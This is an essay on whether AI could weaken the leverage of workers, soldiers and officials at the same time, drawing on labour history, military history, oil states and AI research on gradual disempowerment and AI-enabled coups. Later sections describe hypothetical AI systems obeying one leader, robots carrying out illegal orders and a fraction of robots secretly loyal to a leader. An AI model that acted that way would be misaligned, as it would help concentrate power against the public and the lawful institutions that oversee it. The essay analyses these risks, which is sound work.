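# Will AI weaken workers, soldiers and officials at the same time? Timing, evidence and resistance

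## What hold do workers, soldiers and officials have over those in power?

Governments and large employers depend on other people's work. A ruler cannot collect taxes, guard a border or keep a port open alone, and the people who do these things can stop. Leverage is the bargaining power a group has when others need its cooperation and cannot quickly replace it. Three domains matter most to a state's rulers: labor (paid work in the economy), the military (the armed and security forces) and administration (civilian government staff). Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can each do many kinds of task, could replace people in all three domains at about the same time.

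For workers, the clearest example is a strike. If a city's bus drivers stop work on a Monday morning, hospital shifts start short of staff, shops open late, and the bus company loses fares until it makes an offer or finds other drivers. This puts pressure on the company to meet the drivers' demands even if nobody is persuaded that they deserve more.

Soldiers can refuse an order. If a government tells an infantry company to clear a square of protesters and the company stays in its barracks, the government must find another unit, which will have heard about the first one. Real cases are often less clear. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre, saw the satellite system report incoming American missiles, judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction. Nobody had ordered him to fire, so this was more a departure from procedure than a refused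 order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) nevertheless treats him as a case of human disobedience, and raises the question whether AI systems in control of dangerous weapons could leave any room for it.

Officials seldom have to refuse an order outright, because they can delay it. A department told to cut off a benefit by the end of the month can ask for a legal opinion, send the draft rules back for correction and work through the files in the order they arrived. Six months later the minister may have lost interest or left office. People use this kind of leverage for good and bad ends, and the same delays can stop a reform that voters wanted.

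### Useful, hard to replace, able to act together

A group's leverage depends on how long its employer or government could hold out without it, compared with how long a substitute would take to find. A fruit picker is useful, since the crop rots if nobody picks it, but she has little leverage if a hundred other pickers are waiting at the farm gate, because the farmer can replace her the same day. A new air force pilot takes years to train, so the air force has to keep its existing pilots reasonably content in the meantime.

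Even a group that nobody can replace may have no leverage if its members cannot act together. Slave plantations depended entirely on the people who worked them, but those people gained almost nothing from this because owners and governments used force to keep them from stopping work together. Software can also make it harder for workers to act together, even when it takes over none of their work. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between states, firms, citizens and AI systems, describes how platforms use algorithms to set gig workers' pay, choose whom to hire and monitor performance, and how this breaks up collective bargaining positions faster than workers can organise a response.

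Leverage therefore depends on being hard to replace and able to act together, and being useful guarantees neither. As a result, employment figures can miss AI's effect on leverage. Suppose a bank with 400 clerks installs software that can do their work adequately, though a little worse. The bank may keep the clerks for years because customers prefer them, so they remain as useful as before and the employment figures don't change. But a strike that would once have closed an office would now only lower the quality of service, and both sides know it, so the clerks have lost most of their leverage. Conversely, a firm that dismisses half its staff may find the remaining half much harder to do without.

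### The argument from dependence

If rulers and employers treat people well partly because they need them, they may treat people worse when that need goes away. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and three co-authors made this concern the centre of a paper in January 2025, and published a version of it that year under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that a slow loss of control, with no AI system plotting anything, could end as badly as the sudden loss to a hostile or disobedient system that most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve.

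Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies and states, for all their failures, broadly deliver what people want. People keep them that way explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human labor and thought. An economy that starved its workers would stop producing, and a state that alienated all its clerks would stop governing. Kulveit and colleagues think that people underrate this implicit influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

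If AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most of this work, firms and governments that keep people in their old roles will lose ground to those that do not, so decision-makers will come under pressure to reduce human involvement. As they do, implicit support weakens. Explicit support weakens too, because people who no longer produce anything have less money to spend and fewer ways to make a government respect their votes. A state that lives mainly on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Pressure in one domain also spreads to the others. If this goes far enough, people might become unable to obtain even the resources they need to survive. The authors add that making each AI system obey its designer would not be enough to stop the process, because it does not require any system to disobey.

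A government can depend on its citizens in two ways. If it lives on income tax, it gains when they are healthy and can read, so it may build clinics and schools without anybody threatening it. A government that fears a general strike may build the same clinics and schools to avoid one, and only this second government is responding to leverage. AI that replaced workers would weaken both motives, but perhaps at different speeds. A government could lose its financial reason to invest in its citizens while they could still cause it a great deal of trouble.

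Even people who accept the paper's conclusion disagree about how much each mechanism matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his long commentary *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, strongly agrees with the paper and thinks it could have made its case more forcefully. But he doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He thinks ordinary people already have limited influence, and that it comes from what they could do if pushed: strike, vote, rebel, or not be there to do the work. He considers the ability to rebel physically the paper's most important omission.

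Mowshowitz also points to the many dictatorships that depended on their people and oppressed them anyway. Such regimes had to keep the population alive, able to produce and fight, and short of open revolt, but beyond that they could do much as they liked. This seems right. Dependence limits how badly rulers can treat people, but decent government also needs courts, elections and habits of restraint, which have causes of their own. Losing that dependence would remove the limit, but it doesn't follow that every government would immediately treat its people worse than the limit had allowed.

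In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks owners of capital and workers have depended on each other throughout history, and that capable AI together with humanoid robots could end this dependence. Output, innovation and military power would then no longer depend on the size of a country's population. Elites would have reason to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people who lost their jobs to machines. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but extremely bad outcome, and he allows that progress might slow and AI might affect society much as earlier automation did.

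*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, concedes that states lose their reason to put citizens first once citizens' labor has no economic value. But it expects power to concentrate in relatively few capital owners, executives and senior officials, who would have truthful AI advisers and every motive to keep control. It considers scenarios in which all humans lose power, even though AI systems do what their owners want, about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. That estimate is one person's guess. The disagreement matters to anyone worried about human extinction, but it matters less to bus drivers, infantrymen and clerks, who lose their leverage whether all humans lose power or a few people keep it.

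### What oil states can and cannot show

No country has yet run on AI instead of people, so the argument from dependence has to rely on similar cases. Kulveit and his co-authors compare a state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on taxing its citizens. If rulers who do not need their subjects' taxes also tend to ignore their subjects, that is some evidence for the argument.

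Comparisons with rentier states are often too crude. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is badly wrong about Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog have compared it with Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person (a little over 8,000 dollars a year between 1995 and 2014), and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers spent oil money on welfare where revolt was a credible danger, as it was in Oman.

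Political scientists have long disagreed about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) objected that earlier studies compared different countries over short periods, so some lasting feature of a country might explain both its reliance on oil and its dictatorship. Using data going back as far as 1800, they found no sign that resource wealth holds democracy back. According to a Council on Foreign Relations summary, many versions of their analysis even suggested that it helps.

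*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) then reran the analysis on the same data and allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries moved from autocracy to democracy at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of producers, and at five times the rate when only countries with at least 500 dollars of oil income per person counted as producers. Haber and Menaldo were right that most resource-rich states grew more democratic over time, but states without oil did so faster.

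Andersen and Ross's explanation for the break fits the argument from dependence fairly well. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and the money began to reach rulers. Oil did much to protect dictators only once the revenue was in their own treasuries. This is still a correlation across countries, though, and a later review by Ross (2018), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, reports considerable disagreement about the mechanisms, even though most published studies fit some kind of curse. Andersen and Ross's finding also concerns only dictatorships that fail to end, as they did not study what happens when an existing democracy becomes rich in oil.

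Democracies with oil have often done well. Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil, and UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* (2025) describes its democratic accountability as remarkably high. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports research by Thad Dunning which found that oil-rich countries in Latin America were on average more democratic than their neighbours, and that the region's dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without. The article's regime ratings stop at 2005, before the worst of Venezuela's slide into authoritarian rule, so the regional pattern may be weaker now.

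The comparison with oil states also has a weakness in the other direction, because oil replaces citizens as a source of revenue but rulers still need them for nearly everything else. The sultan of an oil state needs soldiers who will fight for him and clerks who will run his ministries, and he still has reason to fear a revolt. Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's clinics are in good part a result of that fear. AI that could also guard the palace and run the ministries would remove the sultan's remaining needs. Oil states therefore give a fair picture of what happens when ordinary people lose one kind of hold on their rulers and keep others.

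### When the losses come

Staggered loss means the three domains lose leverage at clearly separate times, so at least one still has it while another has lost it. Synchronous loss means they lose it within a period too short for one to help defend another. The remaining window is the time between the first domain's loss of leverage and the last one's.

Suppose, as an invented example, that labor loses its leverage in 2035, administration in 2037 and the military in 2050. The remaining window is fifteen years. For the first two, both officials and soldiers could still obstruct a government that had stopped caring about its workers, and for the other thirteen, soldiers could do so alone. If all three dates fell between 2035 and 2036, the window would be at most a year, and many countries would hold no general election during it. Which of the two patterns a case fits depends on how long one group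 takes to come to another's aid, not on a fixed number of years. That might be weeks for a sympathy strike and several years for a law. Even a long window may go unused, since soldiers may feel no loyalty to strikers.

Workers, soldiers and officials could lose their leverage slowly and still lose it at the same time, which would leave none of them able to help the others. Kulveit and his co-authors describe a gradual process, and Mowshowitz relays an estimate that it might take five to ten years, which is slow only compared with an overnight takeover. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives an argument for putting off work on the problem, which is that the danger would unfold slowly, so people will understand it better later and can respond then. But they can respond later only if some group still has leverage.

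Some writers claim that AI differs from earlier technology in its timing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, warns that waves of automation, "once incremental, may strike entire sectors at once". That warning concerns sectors of the economy, and applying it to armies and ministries is a further step. Carvalho takes that step for the military, and gives the example of Japan's samurai, who lost their position to conscripted peasants with modern rifles after the Meiji restoration in the nineteenth century. The government could do without the samurai, but it still needed a great many men to fight. Capable enough machines might replace soldiers without making another group of fighters necessary.

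This forecast could be wrong in two separate ways. Some earlier technologies may have weakened several groups at once, which would make AI less novel than the claim implies. Or AI may take over office work long before it can replace infantry, in which case it would be decades before all three groups were weakened.

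## Did earlier technologies weaken these groups one at a time?

If earlier machines weakened these groups one at a time, soldiers and officials should have stayed hard to replace while workers lost leverage, and workers should have kept their leverage while armies shrank. Long records from Britain and the United States fit this pattern fairly well up to about 1950, but much less well between 1970 and 1995.

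### Weavers and threshers

Around 1805 a cotton weaver in Bolton, working a handloom at home, could earn about 25 shillings a week. By 1830 the same work paid less than 6. The spread of the power loom, the usual explanation, only partly matches the timing of this fall. One unskilled worker minding steam-driven looms could match several handloom weavers, but Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, when weavers' pay had already fallen by roughly a third. It had about 100,000 in 1833.

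Competition from other weavers did much of the early damage. Plain cotton weaving took a few weeks to learn, and farm workers, Irish migrants and (after 1815) soldiers home from the Napoleonic Wars all took it up. The country needed the cloth, but an employer could easily replace any one weaver. Weavers also found it hard to act together, because the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to band together over pay. Parliament repealed the acts in 1824. By the time machines took over their work, the weavers had already lost most of their leverage.

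Some textile workers had more skill and fought harder. In March 1811 knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, broke 63 of the wide frames that employers were using to make cheap stockings, and the movement spread to other textile districts. The Luddites, named after a legendary machine-breaker, Ned Ludd, usually sent an employer their demands first and broke his machines if he refused. This was a way to bargain when they could not legally strike. The government sent about 12,000 troops, Parliament made frame-breaking a hanging offence in 1812, and by 1816 the movement was over. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, output per worker grew by 46 per cent between 1770 and 1840 while real wages at the lower end stagnated or fell.

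Farm labourers depended on threshing, beating grain loose from its husk with a flail, for up to half of their winter income. Horse-driven threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-driven ones about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking the machines, and the unrest soon reached 45 counties. Many of the threatening letters farmers received were signed "Captain Swing", the name of an invented avenger.

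Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, added machines listed in farming surveys, and compared the machines' locations with riot records for 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 per cent in parishes with no known machine and 26.1 per cent in parishes with at least one.

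This comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot may have avoided buying a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes entirely on clay had about half as many machines as parishes without clay. Clay parishes had been no calmer than others before 1830 and spent about as much on poor relief, but they had fewer riots in 1830, which suggests that the machines contributed to the unrest.

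There is good evidence that machines caused riots, but the estimated size of the effect is hard to believe. By this method, one extra machine led to more than six extra riots, when the average parish had 0.3. That is more than sixteen times what the plain correlation implies. Missing data explains part of the gap, since the newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked one.

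Labourers who could find other work rioted less. The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearer to a manufacturing town, although Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive because it rests on simple correlations.

Army units put the riots down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. In 1830 the government still depended entirely on human soldiers, so labourers and soldiers did not lose power at the same time. But this did not help the labourers, because the soldiers obeyed orders.

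The riots may still have partly succeeded. The abstract of an earlier draft, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that the adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article does not repeat this claim, so the claim is weak evidence that machine-breaking worked.

The evidence of a political effect is better. In the spring of 1831 Britain held an election that was in effect a referendum on widening the vote. At most 3 per cent of English people could vote, and the farm labourers were not among them. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each nearby riot raised the share of seats that pro-reform candidates won there by 0.47 percentage points. The same riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election,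 which took place before most of them, so the areas with riots were probably not just more reformist to begin with.

The average reform share rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent between the two elections. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots. However, an average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at their estimate of 0.47 points per riot, these would account for only about a third. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large.

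The same two economists later qualified the result in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize*, a study of the March 1831 vote in which the reform bill survived in the House of Commons by 302 to 301. Rural violence had no effect on how members voted, urban violence had some, and petitions and peaceful meetings had more. Both findings can be true, because voters near the riots may have reacted at the next election even though the sitting members had not.

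The Great Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4 and 6 per cent of the population. Frightened property owners shared power with slightly less wealthy ones, but the labourers who had rioted did not get the vote.

Machines kept weakening workers one trade at a time for the rest of the century, and a trade could keep its leverage until a substitute was in place. On 24 April 1907 New York's lamplighters went on strike and 25,000 gaslights stayed dark. At nine that evening the only bright public places were a few roads through Central Park that already had electric lamps.

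### Why armies grew and then shrank

While machines were replacing threshers, the great powers came to need far more soldiers. Without railways, an army had to carry its food or take it from the surrounding land. A large army had to keep moving or starve, and an army of several million would have starved quickly. In 1859, during its campaign in Italy, France became the first country to make major military use of railways. Trains could now bring up men, food and ammunition together, and the telegraph let generals command forces spread over hundreds of miles. States could then put a tenth of their population under arms.

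Historians had long said that railways affected the size of armies. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) tried to measure how much, using data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. In war years, the average army nearly doubled from the seventeenth century to the eighteenth, nearly tripled in the nineteenth, and grew almost sixfold in the twentieth. The share of the population in uniform changed little until the twentieth century, when it rose steeply.

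Onorato and colleagues looked for breaks in army size at 1789, when the French Revolution began, at 1859, and at 1970, a threshold year for cruise missiles. Armies were larger after 1859 and smaller after 1970. They found no clear change after 1789, even though many political scientists credit the Revolution and its idea of a nation in arms with creating the mass army. When they controlled for the length of each country's railways and whether it had cruise missiles, the effects of the 1859 and 1970 dates shrank and lost statistical significance, as one would expect if the dates had been standing in for the technology.

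Armies became smaller because radar, lasers, satellites and guided missiles let a country strike a distant target without first moving a large force towards it. Soviet planners worried about this from the late 1970s, because their plan for a war in Europe relied on moving a huge army west quickly.

Onorato and colleagues make a stronger case for railways than for missiles. Their railway result would be misleading if governments built more railways because they wanted big armies. But they cite research showing that governments expecting war usually took over or rerouted lines and rarely built more. They admit that they have no similar evidence for missiles. Countries that acquired cruise missiles also had nuclear allies or nuclear weapons, and either could have made a mass army seem unnecessary. The military historian Showalter (2017) points out in *The Making of Mass Warfare 1789-1918* that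 population growth also enlarged armies. However, it cannot explain why a larger share of the population served.

### What mass armies won for ordinary people

A state that conscripts millions of men also needs them to fight willingly. In Ticchi and Vindigni's theory, set out in *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), conscripts make an effort only if they stand to gain from it, so a small ruling group that wants a mass army has a reason to promise them a share of the country's income.

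The evidence on voting rights partly supports this. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, compared countries since the Napoleonic Wars and found that conscription made extensions of the vote more likely, but only during wars. This fits the idea of leverage, since a government needs its conscripts most when it is fighting. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied Europe between 1820 and 1938 and found that fear of revolution played a stronger role than war, with only some evidence that war also led to reform.

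Taxes on the rich followed mass war more closely. Scheve and Stasavage's *The Conscription of Wealth* argues that once the state had conscripted the poor, people demanded that the rich pay more to share the burden fairly. *Taxation as Compensation*, the New Rambler Review's review of their later book *Taxing the Rich*, reports that in advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War, the top rate of income tax rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in 1920. In those that did not mobilise, it rose from 10 to 17 per cent. The gap after the Second World War was smaller, partly because countries that had stayed out also raised their rates.

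Critics mostly accept the link between war and taxes but question the explanation. The Cato Institute's review of *Taxing the Rich* objects that the book offers only two pieces of evidence that ideas of fairness drove the change. In *War, inequality, and taxation*, Dorr and Shin (2020) describe a class conflict and argue that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where the rich lacked the resources to prevent it. This second objection is more relevant to leverage, because it suggests that conscripts could make a strong claim on the rich and still lose if the rich were strong enough.

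Democracy by itself seems to have done less. EuropeNow's review of *Taxing the Rich* reports that Scheve and Stasavage found little sign that widening the vote raised taxes on the rich, and that supporters of such taxes were increasingly on the defensive as memories of the world wars faded. In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2016), Scheve and Stasavage say they don't expect the conditions that favored these taxes to return soon, because they think those conditions depended partly on military technology. If they are right, ordinary people lost one of their strongest claims on the rich decades before AI systems could replace any soldiers.

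### The office

Office machines at first increased the number of clerical workers. Remington began selling typewriters in 1874. The American clerical workforce grew from about 877,000 in 1900, or 3 per cent of all workers, to more than 7 million in 1950, or 12 per cent. Typewriters made each letter cheaper to produce, and organisations responded by producing far more letters.

Punched cards, which store data as holes that a machine can count and sort, also added to the work of government. Herman Hollerith's card machines tabulated the United States census of 1890. By the late 1930s the new Social Security programme was using punched cards to track the earnings of tens of millions of workers. Officials could hardly have run the programme without the machines, and they still needed thousands of clerks.

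Clerks grew more numerous, but many became easier to replace. In the 1860s a clerk was often a man who knew the whole business and hoped to become a partner. A typist in the 1920s was usually a woman who earned less and whose employer could replace her within a week. Women made up under 3 per cent of American clerical workers in 1870 and about half by 1930. Government offices changed less, because civil service rules protected many of their staff from dismissal.

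Computers reduced the discretion of some officials. In 2002, the public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this change in the Dutch systems for student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once read each file and decided the case. By the 1990s, computers made nearly all the routine decisions, while staff answered questions and dealt with complaints. Officials who no longer handled the files could not delay them, so they lost much of the leverage that comes from working slowly.

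Programmers and lawyers still had to turn the law into software, and they gained the influence that the caseworkers had lost. Discretion therefore moved to a smaller group within the administration. The change came first in high-volume work with clear rules, and computers in the 1990s did not decide whether to prosecute a company or how to negotiate a treaty.

Between 1870 and 1945, technology raised demand for factory workers, soldiers and clerks at the same time. By the end of the Second World War, governments needed all three in numbers no earlier state had needed. If technology raised the leverage of all three groups together, it might also be able to lower it for all of them at once.

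### The overlap of 1970 to 1995

The claim that earlier technologies weakened these groups one at a time is hardest to defend for the 25 years after 1970, when unions, armed forces and civilian government staff all shrank in the United States and Britain. The table gives rounded figures from official surveys and staff counts.

| | 1970s | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| US employees in a union | 24% (1973) | 15% |
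| US active-duty forces | 3.1 million (1970) | 1.5 million |
| US federal civilian staff, without the postal service | 2.2 million (1970) | 2.0 million |
| British union members | 13 million (1979) | 8 million |
| British armed forces | 370,000 (1970) | 230,000 |
| British civil servants | 730,000 (1979) | 520,000 |

In the United States, the declines came at different times. The armed forces shrank by about a million people in the 1970s, mostly as the Vietnam War wound down, and by another half a million after the Cold War. Union membership fell fastest in the early 1980s. Federal civilian staff numbers barely changed until President Clinton began cutting them in 1993. That was about twenty years after the draft ended in 1973, long enough for voters to change the government several times.

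In Britain the losses came closer together. The last conscripts left the army in 1963, so the country already had a small professional force when Margaret Thatcher took office in 1979. Over the next decade her government weakened both workers and officials by passing laws that restricted strikes and by cutting the civil service. From 1988 it moved officials into separate agencies with their own managers, and by 1996 departments and agencies were setting their own staff's pay, which made it harder to organise a strike across the whole service.

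A group can shrink without losing leverage, though. To attract volunteers as it gave up the draft, the United States more than doubled the basic pay of new recruits in 1971. The soldiers who remained were better trained and took longer to replace. Ordinary citizens lost some leverage when the mass army ended, because the state no longer needed most of them to fight, but serving soldiers probably gained some.

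American officials also became better organised while industrial workers grew weaker. About 23 per cent of government employees belonged to a union in 1973, and about 38 per cent in 1995. In Britain, about three-fifths of public employees were still union members in 1995, compared with about a fifth of private-sector employees.

Policy probably explains more of the overlap than technology does. Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, says reforms under Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan weakened unions, though only in a background remark. Reagan's dismissal of striking air traffic controllers in 1981 is the best-known American example of this tougher approach to unions.

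Comparison with Canada makes a better argument. Canada had much the same machines and similar industries to the United States, and in the early 1960s a similar share of its workers belonged to unions. By the mid-1990s the Canadian share was about twice the American one. If computers and industrial robots had been the main cause of the American decline, Canadian unions should have shrunk too.

The same is true of armies. Britain decided in 1957 to end conscription, well before the cruise missiles of the 1970s, to save money and rely on nuclear weapons. The United States ended its draft after the Vietnam War had made it deeply unpopular. France and Germany had access to similar weapons and still conscripted young men in 1995. Much of the fall in British civil service numbers came from selling or contracting out places such as naval dockyards and ordnance factories, where people still did the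 work for another employer.

Technology still had some influence. Container shipping and cheap telephone calls made it easier for firms to move factories abroad, and a union has less leverage when its employer can leave, whatever the law says. Governments may also have felt freer to confront unions because they depended less on the industries where unions were strong. These effects are hard to separate from those of policy, and the Canadian comparison suggests only that technology was not enough by itself.

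The claim that these groups never weakened together is therefore too strong. Workers and officials in Britain both lost power in the 1980s, a generation after the country had stopped needing a mass army. But no earlier technology let a government do without people as workers, soldiers and officials all at once. While the Thatcher government was confronting the unions, it still needed people to enforce its laws and fight its wars, and one of its first acts in May 1979 was to raise the pay of the police and the armed forces.

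## Why might general-purpose AI replace all three groups at once?

Threshing machines replaced workers who threshed grain by hand but could not do the work of soldiers or officials, so countries that used them still needed people for those jobs. People who expect AI to be different point to several mechanisms. Some would make machines capable of all three groups' work at about the same time, and others would push organisations to use those machines once they exist.

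### Causes the three domains share

One AI system can serve many occupations. The original version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with the calculator, which did the arithmetic but left a person to decide when arithmetic would help. AI systems increasingly do both. A system that can read a contract can probably also read a benefit claim or an intelligence report, so an improvement made for law firms may soon reach ministries and military headquarters.

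A person takes years to train, whereas running another copy of an AI system takes only computing power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) estimate that one company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies by 2030 if AI needed no more computation than a human brain, and they think the upper end is more likely. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of ten thousand.

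Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for an American worker. A million copies would therefore do the work of about 5 million people, which is far too few to staff a large economy, let alone its army and ministries. At that end of the range, businesses, the army and ministries would compete for computing power, and whichever could pay most would automate first.

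Firms and armies would also adopt these systems for fear of falling behind their rivals, a pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Davidson and colleagues think this kind of fear already drives part of the military competition between the United States and China.

A tax office faces less pressure to automate, because no rival office is trying to take its taxpayers. But governments have other reasons to automate their administration. Software may be faster and cheaper, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if a government could control them, would not build up their own power bases or challenge orders out of conviction. Officials' ability to raise legal objections and delay a minister's plans could therefore become a reason to replace them, even if the software saves no money.

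AI companies can also use their systems to do AI research. If this made progress much faster, Davidson and colleagues argue, many capabilities might appear at around the same time. Suppose that at the current pace AI would master clerks' work ten years before it mastered infantry work. If research went ten times as fast, the gap would shrink to one year. The gap would shrink this much only if research is what delays the slower group's replacement. Robots also need factories and field trials, which faster research may not speed up nearly as much.

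Even Davidson and colleagues expect organisations to automate gradually. The diffusion lag is economists' term for the delay between a technology being able to do a task and organisations using it widely. Because of this lag, AI could replace workers, soldiers and officials at different times even if it became able to do their work at the same time. But slow adoption would not necessarily preserve people's leverage, because they can lose it while they still have their jobs, like the bank clerks whose employer had adequate software.

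Losing influence in one domain could also weaken people's influence in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit lobbying for looser rules and changing public opinion. If the state then supports the people who lost their jobs, they rely on it for income, while it no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that using the state to protect people from the economy could give the state leverage over them.

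Kulveit and colleagues allow that different parts of society may slip out of human control at different rates. But they argue that a loss of control in one part will spread to others, because whoever gains power there has the means and the motive to use it elsewhere. Their example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape government policy and culture, though many governments did eventually restrict smoking. They write about the economy, culture and states, and treat armies and ministries together as parts of the state. They give good reasons to expect that workers' loss of influence would spread to the state, but say much less about whether it would reach soldiers and officials at the same time.

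### AI staff who answer to one person

Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on coups, but their argument applies to all three groups. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and other workers, a leader could replace them with systems trained to obey only him, and would no longer need anyone's support.

This argument has two stated preconditions. First, AI must become far more capable than it was in April 2025, when Davidson and colleagues published their report. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategy and public administration, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Second, governments and armies must deploy these systems in important roles. A leader who had such AI only on a company's servers would still need human soldiers and officials.

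They do not think AI systems will be blindly loyal to leaders by default. They expect strong pressure for military and government AI to follow the law, but explain how that pressure might fail. In one scenario, tension with a rival power leaves an army little time to test its new robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some situations.

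It is also hard to say exactly what a lawful AI official should do. If a president and a court disagree about whether an order is legal, an AI system needs some rule for choosing between them. Human officials face the same problem, but thousands of them decide separately and some will refuse, whereas copies of one AI system would probably all make the same choice.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says he is not confident that the text of the US Constitution rules out a robot army that follows only the president's orders, although he thinks such an army would violate the Constitution's intention. He also thinks it could be enough for a leader if a tenth of the robots were secretly loyal to that leader and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

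If Davidson is right, soldiers could lose their leverage first, and officials and workers could lose theirs soon afterwards for political reasons. A leader who no longer feared that soldiers would refuse orders could dismiss stubborn officials and break up strikes. Breaking up a strike at a power station would not restore electricity unless the strikers' work got done, and Davidson and colleagues assume that AI could do it. If it couldn't, the leader would have to force the engineers back to work, as slave owners forced people they depended on. The engineers would still be hard to replace, but acting together would be much more dangerous for them.

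### Gradual and sudden displacement

Machines can displace people from paid work slowly or abruptly, even when the technology improves smoothly. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper by Google DeepMind researchers, explains why using a model of competing firms. It distinguishes competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which determines how well a firm works as it grows.

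Their example has 14 people. Six are coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six are writers with the reverse scores. The other two are coordinators, who score 1 at both tasks but help the others work together. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding score and average writing score, so it is low if either average is low. A coder working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. Three coders and three writers together average 5 at each task, so their firm's competence is 5.

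Coordination limits how large a firm should be. The level of coordination is 0.75 for coders and writers, which makes the best size 1.75/(1 − 0.75) − 1, or six people. A larger firm would lose more to meetings and misunderstandings than it gained from dividing up the work. The best size grows without limit as coordination rises towards 1, and above 1 a bigger firm always produces more per worker.

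Before AI arrives, the 14 people form two balanced firms of seven. Coders and writers each earn 4.15 and coordinators 2.41, in units where running one copy of the AI costs 1. Then firms gain access to AI that is about as competent and as good at coordinating as the average person working alone. Everyone keeps their job because the balanced teams still outperform the AI. But the AI's output pushes prices down, so pay falls to 2.90 for coders and writers and 1.30 for coordinators.

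If the AI then becomes better than any person at both tasks but no better at coordinating, coders and writers end up in a small side market, where they earn 0.39. Coordinators, who now work with the AI, earn 0.48. If the AI's coordination passes 1 while its task skills stay modest, a single giant AI firm takes over the large market and some coordinators lose their jobs. If the AI is better than people at everything and its coordination passes 1, all the coordinators lose their jobs, but coders and writers still have work in the side market.

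They keep that work partly because the example assumes that anyone outside a firm gets only 0.25, so they will accept very low pay. When Imas and colleagues raise this figure to 1, the cost of one AI copy, coders and writers can lose their jobs in two ways.

In the gradual case, coders and writers work in the same firm as the AI, which coordinates almost as well as the human coordinators. As the AI's score at both tasks rises from 3 to about 3.3, the firm cuts its coders and writers smoothly from 4.58 to none. (The model allows fractions of a person.)

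In the sudden case, all twelve coders and writers start in human-only firms. The AI's task score stays fixed at 4 and only its coordination improves. When coordination is 0.80, the paper's formula gives about 12.2 units of output per AI copy, compared with 13.8 per person in a balanced team. Near 0.85, output per copy matches output per person. People and copies now cost the same, so the human firms can no longer compete, and the number of coders and writers in work drops from twelve to zero, even though the AI's task score is still below the human teams' 5.

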